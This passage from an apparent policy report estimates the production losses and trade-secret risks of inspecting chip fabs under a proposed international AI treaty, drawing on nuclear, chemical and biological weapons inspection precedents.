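The dispute over access may have delayed the Resende plant longer than any inspection did. Brazil needed the IAEA's approval to start enriching, and seven months passed between the April visit and the agreement. The plant also lacked a Brazilian licence, so the dispute may not have been the only cause of delay. If a single bottleneck EUV scanner sat idle for seven months, a fab would lose about $1.3 billion, at the earlier estimate of $261,000 an hour. A new fab would lose less at first, because its scanners would not start at full speed, but its operator would still want to settle the inspection terms before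 installing them.

### Who leaked centrifuge designs

The most damaging known leak came from an insider. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked in the Netherlands in the early 1970s for a subcontractor to URENCO's Dutch partner. His job gave him access to centrifuge designs, and he took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme. Squassoni and Fite note that Khan admitted in 2004 to supplying enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

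Khan left the Netherlands years before the Hexapartite project gave inspectors access to cascade halls. Schaab had also worked for a company that developed centrifuges. Both men, like most of the people in the chip cases, had access to technical information that an inspector in a cascade hall would not have seen.

There seems to be no public case of an IAEA inspector leaking a centrifuge design. Some people at the 2009 conference still worried about leaks because IAEA staff, unlike staff at Euratom and the enrichment companies, did not have security clearances. Friend's summary of their concerns does not mention an actual leak.

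The absence of known leaks is reassuring, but it can't prove that the risk is tiny. Even if none of ABACC's 350 unannounced inspections led to a leak, the true rate could still be as high as about one in 120 visits, at 95% confidence. It would take about 30,000 visits without a leak to show that the rate was below one in 10,000, and that assumes somebody would have noticed every leak.

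## Cost estimates and proposals for inspecting fabs

No fab has been inspected under a treaty, so nobody can measure how often inspectors would leak a recipe or stop a tool. Researchers have produced only a few proposals for AI agreements and one rough estimate of what inspections would cost. The proposals cover in some detail how to catch a cheating operator, but include little about what an honest operator would lose from inspections.

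### What the proposals ask of fabs

*How to Catch a GPU* compares eight detailed proposals for enforcing an AI agreement. Seven would send inspectors to data centres. Only three would also send them to fabs: those by Wasil and colleagues, Scher and Thiergart, and Harack, Trager and colleagues (in *Verification for International AI Governance*). Six would track chips as fabs produce them, which can be done without a visit if the fab's operator hands over its records.

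The fab measures Baker lists, such as sensors on the tools and checks at the gates, overlap on purpose, so an operator who defeated one would still face another. Baker offers the list as evidence that nuclear methods could work for chips, not as a policy recommendation.

Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors could also stay at a fab all the time. Scher and Thiergart rate fab inspections as highly feasible and think governments could have them running within a year.

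*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a full draft treaty. Its article on chip production covers fabs, makers of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need), and the plants that test, package and assemble the chips. The article would halt AI-chip production wherever monitoring was not feasible and let the United States and China limit annual output. It leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that negotiators would have to write.

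The draft would allow more automated checks and less access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive data centres, but its article on chip production has no such clause. Most AI chips come from Taiwan. Under the draft, Taiwan is expected to accept inspections without being a party, as it already does at its nuclear sites. The United States and China would each pursue their own checks, so a Taiwanese fab might have to admit Chinese officials.

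The same draft would restrict research into better ways of making AI chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests working with fabs to make sure that new chips do not come from banned research, and with the companies that sell chip-design software to see who is using it. Such a ban would be much harder on a fab than a limit on numbers, because inspectors would have to compare this year's recipes with last year's to find out whether a process had improved, and recipes are what operators most want to hide.

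Several other works briefly call for access to fabs. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says all relevant fabs would probably need monitoring, because unregistered chips could otherwise reach secret data centres. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* says governments could confirm that a fab has closed from satellite images and its electricity use, without going inside. Ilhan and colleagues would reserve the strictest checks for the most critical chips. That would spare fabs that make only ordinary chips, but a fab that makes AI chips and phone processors on the same tools would gain little.

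The table shows how far the more detailed works consider the operator's losses.

| Work | Lost production | Secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Baker | An estimate for data centres, with a warning about fabs | Leaves open whether inspectors could avoid seeing valuable research |
| Wasil and colleagues | Not discussed | Limited access for inspectors, in general terms |
| Scher and Thiergart | Not discussed for fab inspections | Precautions for chip designs only |
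| *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* | Accepts that industry would bear costs, without a figure | Accepts that sensitive information might leak |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | Outside its scope | Outside its scope |

When these researchers discuss secrecy, they mostly treat it as a problem for governments. Harack and colleagues write that a state may believe the openness needed to prove its compliance would make it less secure. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that even basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other sensitive information. A fab operator has a similar worry about its list of tools, but it can lose customers to a rival in a friendly country, which its own government might not consider a loss.

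### Rebuilding Baker's estimate

Baker tried to find out whether inspecting AI chips would cost the world more than inspecting nuclear sites does. The nuclear half of the estimate needs only one line:

share of world output lost = industry's share of world output × days lost ÷ 365

Sales of nuclear energy make up about 0.4% of world output. If the average site loses two days of production a year to inspections, the loss is 0.4% × 2 ÷ 365, or about 0.002% of world output. With world output rounded to $100 trillion, that is about $2 billion a year.

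The two days of lost operating time are an assumption. Baker cites an IAEA article in which the annual stocktaking at a large site takes up to ten inspectors 7 to 14 days, but the article gives no average for lost time. Two days is probably too many for centrifuge plants, which usually keep running through their stocktaking. Power reactors have to shut down for refuelling anyway, and inspectors can check the fuel then.

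Baker's figure for AI chips, 0.006% of world output, covers inspections of data centres and leaves out the cost of stopping fabs. Inspectors would pick installed chips at random and check that nobody had tampered with them. For a 90% chance of finding at least one bad chip, they need a sample of roughly this size:

share of chips to examine = 2.3 ÷ number of chips needed to cheat

Baker assumes that serious cheating would take 10,000 chips running for a year, so inspectors would examine 0.023% of all chips annually. If each examination puts 100 chips out of use for a day, the lost computing time is 0.023% × 100 ÷ 365, or 0.006%. To be cautious, Baker then supposes that AI chips produce everything in the world economy, so the loss would be 0.006% of world output. The real cost would be much lower because AI chips produce only part of that output, but it would be ten times higher if cheating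 took only 1,000 chips.

Baker warns that these calculations are extremely rough. They also assume that inspectors could verify a fab's production without interrupting it, for example by monitoring what goes into and out of each machine. If they couldn't, Baker says, the costs could be much higher.

Inspectors could cause a large loss without stopping a tool if they tested sample chips as Wasil and colleagues suggest. Suppose a fab finishes 1,440 wafers a day with 60 AI chips on each, or 31.5 million chips a year, and inspectors want a 90% chance of detecting 10,000 chips that lack a required feature. Baker's formula gives a sample of about 7,300 chips. If the tests destroy finished chips, the fab loses about $2 million, at $17,000 a wafer.

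Testing unfinished chips could cost the fab more because they are still joined together on the wafer. The 10,000 bad chips might all be on 167 wafers, so inspectors would have to take one chip from each of 7,300 wafers. If the fab had to scrap those wafers, it would lose $124 million, or 1.4% of its annual output. Inspectors should therefore test finished chips where they can, or use the fab's own measuring tools so that unfinished wafers can go back into production.

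### Two lost days at one fab

If inspections closed a fab for two days a year, as Baker assumes for nuclear sites, it would lose 2 ÷ 365, or 0.55%, of its annual output. For a large fab with ten EUV scanners, this would cost about $113 million. That estimate assumes that all ten scanners are bottleneck tools, that each is available 90% of the time, and that an hour on one is worth $261,000, as in the earlier example. Together they would run for 78,840 hours a year and produce about $20.6 billion of wafers.

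Closing the whole fab would cost more than this, because the tools would not all restart at once. If each scanner needed 6.5 hours to recover, the recovery time alone would add $17 million. But inspectors have little reason to close a whole fab, because they can inspect its scanners one at a time.

### A model year of inspections

A more realistic year might have one inventory and four short visits. How much production the fab lost would depend on the rule for touching its tools:

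- **Look without touching:** inspectors count the scanners and read any serial numbers they can see, but never see inside a machine.
- **Inspect during maintenance:** they also look inside scanners that engineers have already opened.
- **Stop tools on demand:** they choose a running scanner, and the operator has to stop and open it.

The calculation uses the fab with ten scanners and the following assumptions. Apart from the recovery time, they are invented.

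- The inventory takes ten inspectors five days. Each short visit takes two inspectors one day.
- Where the rule allows it, inspectors look inside two scanners during the inventory and one on each short visit, making six a year.
- Looking inside a stopped scanner takes two hours, and recovery takes another 6.5. The recovery time comes from Edwards Vacuum's figures for other kinds of tool.
- Under the maintenance rule, a suitable scanner is always open when inspectors need one, and they delay the engineers by half an hour.
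- Each of the five visits costs one more hour on one scanner, because people get in each other's way.
- The fab never makes up a lost hour, and there are no accidents or leaks.

| Rule | Scanner-hours lost | Lost production | Share of annual output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look without touching | 5 | $1.3 million | 0.006% |
| Inspect during maintenance | 8 | $2.1 million | 0.010% |
| Stop tools on demand | 56 | $14.6 million | 0.071% |
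| Close the fab for two days | 432 | $113 million | 0.55% |

Even stopping tools on demand costs only about an eighth as much as closing the fab for two days. The fab would lose as much as in a closure only if it had to stop and open all ten scanners on all five visits.

The percentages depend on the recovery time but not on the value of a wafer. If recovery took 48 hours, the time it takes to replace a mirror in an older EUV scanner, stopping tools on demand would cost $80 million a year, or 0.39% of output. Toolmakers must know roughly how long a scanner takes to recover after someone opens it, and publishing that number would improve this estimate more than anything else.

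Seeing inside six scanners during maintenance costs only $800,000 more than seeing inside none. But the operator would know most of the maintenance schedule in advance, so inspectors might want the right to stop one scanner of their choice each year. If they used that right for one of the six, the annual cost would rise from $2.1 million to $4.2 million.

Escorts would add little to the total cost. The five visits total 58 inspector-days. With one escort per inspector at $1,000 a day, the fab would spend $58,000, which it earns from one scanner in about 13 minutes. Covering screens and editing logs might cost several times that and still be a minor expense.

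The inspectorate could also be small. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes inspections of data centres, fabs and chip stores as possible today, but labour-intensive. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 facilities that make cutting-edge AI chips. Five visits to each of 20 fabs would be 100 visits a year, compared with about 2,900 inspections by the IAEA, and would take 1,160 inspector-days, or about six people's working time. (The inspectorate would need at least ten people, because the inventory needs that many at once.)

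Keeping two inspectors on duty at each fab around the clock would take about 200 people. The draft treaty would also cover memory, packaging and assembly plants, which would raise either number.

A single leak could cost far more than this lost production. Prosecutors estimated that the stolen notebook cost Samsung $3.4 billion in sales in one year. If inspectors caused a leak on that scale once in every 1,200 visits, the average cost per visit would equal the cost of the production lost by stopping tools on demand. Under the maintenance rule, one leak in about 8,000 visits would match the cost of lost production. Nobody knows the actual rate, but an operator negotiating an inspection agreement should probably focus more on what inspectors may learn than on how long they may stay.

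### Centrifuge rules in a fab

Most of the rules that protect secrets at enrichment plants have an obvious equivalent in a fab, but none transfers perfectly.

| Enrichment plant | Fab equivalent | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed route through the cascade hall | Agreed route past the scanners and through the sub fab | The operator could hide a tool away from the route |
| Covers over displays and secret parts | Covers over screens, labels and windows | Inspectors may need the process data that the covers hide |
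| Sealed detector carried by staff | Camera held by a technician, or readings from the fab's measuring tools | The operator controls the measuring tools' software |
| Photographs stored on site under joint seal | Photographs, floor plans and wafer logs stored the same way | Floor plans go out of date, and inspectors can memorize logs |
| Yes-or-no enrichment monitor | Program that reports whether the wafers match permitted designs | The program relies on the operator's files |
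| Weighing cylinders that enter and leave | Counting boxes of wafers at the gate | Boxes are small, and forbidden chips look like permitted ones |

Inspection routes probably transfer best, because scanners are large and hard to move. The operator could still hide a smaller tool elsewhere, so inspectors should be able to choose one or two detours during each visit. The operator would need a few minutes to cover the screens along the way.

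Reference photographs would be less useful in a fab than in a cascade hall. Pipes between centrifuges normally stay in place, so any change deserves an explanation. Fabs add and replace tools all the time, so an inspector comparing photographs would find many innocent differences. The operator could record each change in a mailbox like the one Boyer and colleagues proposed for uranium cylinders, and inspectors could check whether the floor matched the latest entry.

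A curtain can hide a centrifuge bearing, but a chip recipe is mostly software, which few visitors would see anyway. Covering equipment does little harm to an inspection that only counts tools, but it can't protect a recipe that inspectors need to read. A fab operator could switch to forbidden chips by loading a different mask and recipe, without moving any equipment, whereas the operator of an enrichment plant would usually have to rearrange pipes to make bomb-grade uranium.

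On the other hand, chips take much longer to make. A batch of forbidden chips would be in the fab for about 90 days. Inspectors who make four visits at random times in a year would have a 68% chance of being there at least once during that period. At a uranium enrichment cascade hall where the cheating lasts 30 days, the chance would be 29%.

Inspectors would still have to find the wafers with forbidden chips. If 1% of the 3,600 boxes of wafers in a fab contained such chips, inspectors would need to check about 230 boxes for a 90% chance of finding at least one that did.

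Inspectors would also have to recognize what they found. Baker sees no obvious equivalent in AI to the telltale particles that uranium enrichment leaves behind. Inspectors who wiped a surface in a fab might not learn which chips it was making, and they might collect some of its cleaning solution, whose composition TSMC has asked a court to keep secret.

The draft treaty would identify AI chips by their large amount of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI. But manufacturers attach the memory only during packaging, after the processor has left the production line. On an unfinished wafer, inspectors could check only the circuits, and they would need the customer's design to identify them with confidence.

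An isolated computer at the fab could serve as an information barrier, reading the designs and wafer logs and reporting only whether every wafer matched a permitted design. Inspectors would still need to know that the operator had given it the real files. They could pick some finished chips at random and have an agreed laboratory compare them with those files. The laboratory would see the designs, so customers would have to trust it.

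Packaging plants may be a better place than fabs for a simple count of AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* notes that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory, and that TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that AI chips use. Inspectors there could count processors as they are joined to their memory, without learning how the fabs made either part. They would still need some checks at the fab to make sure that no wafers had gone to an undeclared packaging plant.

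Gate checks have a precedent in a 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors stationed outside a missile factory could weigh, and in some cases X-ray, any departing vehicle large enough to carry a banned missile. Chips are much easier to smuggle. At 60 chips per wafer, one box holds 1,500 chips, so the 10,000 that Baker treats as a serious violation would fit in seven boxes, which a small van could carry. Inspectors would therefore have to check almost every vehicle, and doing so would reveal the fab's daily output.

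Inspecting a fab also requires consent from more parties than inspecting an enrichment plant, because toolmakers and customers own some of the secrets. Unless the inspection terms also bound those companies, an operator could refuse a request by citing a supplier's contract, and inspectors could not easily tell whether the reason was genuine.

### The rejected bioweapons inspections

Sceptics can point to a proposed inspection protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention, which failed partly because of company secrets. The convention has banned germ weapons since 1975 but has no inspectors. In the 1990s, governments began negotiating the protocol, which would have sent inspectors to places such as vaccine plants and laboratories.

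In July 2001, the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told delegations in Geneva that the United States would not support the draft. He argued that the draft would not make cheating easier to detect and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The American drug industry had also opposed routine visits. The talks collapsed, and the convention still had no inspectors more than 20 years later.

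Fabs share two features that make biotech plants hard to inspect. A fermenter can grow a vaccine or a biological weapon, and a lithography scanner can print a phone processor or an AI chip. In both industries, companies spend years perfecting a process that a competitor could copy from a few pages. The United States rejected the draft protocol even though it included managed access.

The objection that inspections would not work is weaker for chip fabs than for germ weapons. Germ weapons need only a little equipment, which many ordinary laboratories have, and an operator can sterilize a fermenter within hours. Advanced chips come from a few enormous buildings and take three months to make. A better chance of catching cheating can justify more risk to trade secrets.

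The United States had also accepted inspections in the chemical industry when it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997. American chemical companies supported ratification and had helped work out the rules for visits. Wasil and colleagues write that inspectors take an initial tour, draw up a plan, inspect the site and review its records. They inspect more intensively where the chemicals are more dangerous. But the method suits chemicals better than chips, because inspectors can test a sample for a banned substance.

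Chip companies would have a stronger reason to accept inspections than drug companies had in 2001. A drug company could keep inspectors out and carry on as before, but under the draft superintelligence treaty, a fab that could not be monitored would have to stop making AI chips. For the fab with ten scanners, a year of stopping tools on demand would cost about as much as closing for six hours.

That incentive exists only if governments agree to the treaty, and chipmakers could lobby against it. TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board, so its objections would probably carry more weight than any single drug company's.

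Baker notes that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the IAEA's early inspections covered only research reactors. Two governments could likewise start small by letting each other count the scanners at one fab, with no right to open a machine or read a recipe. Even a few such visits would replace some of the invented numbers in the model year with real ones.
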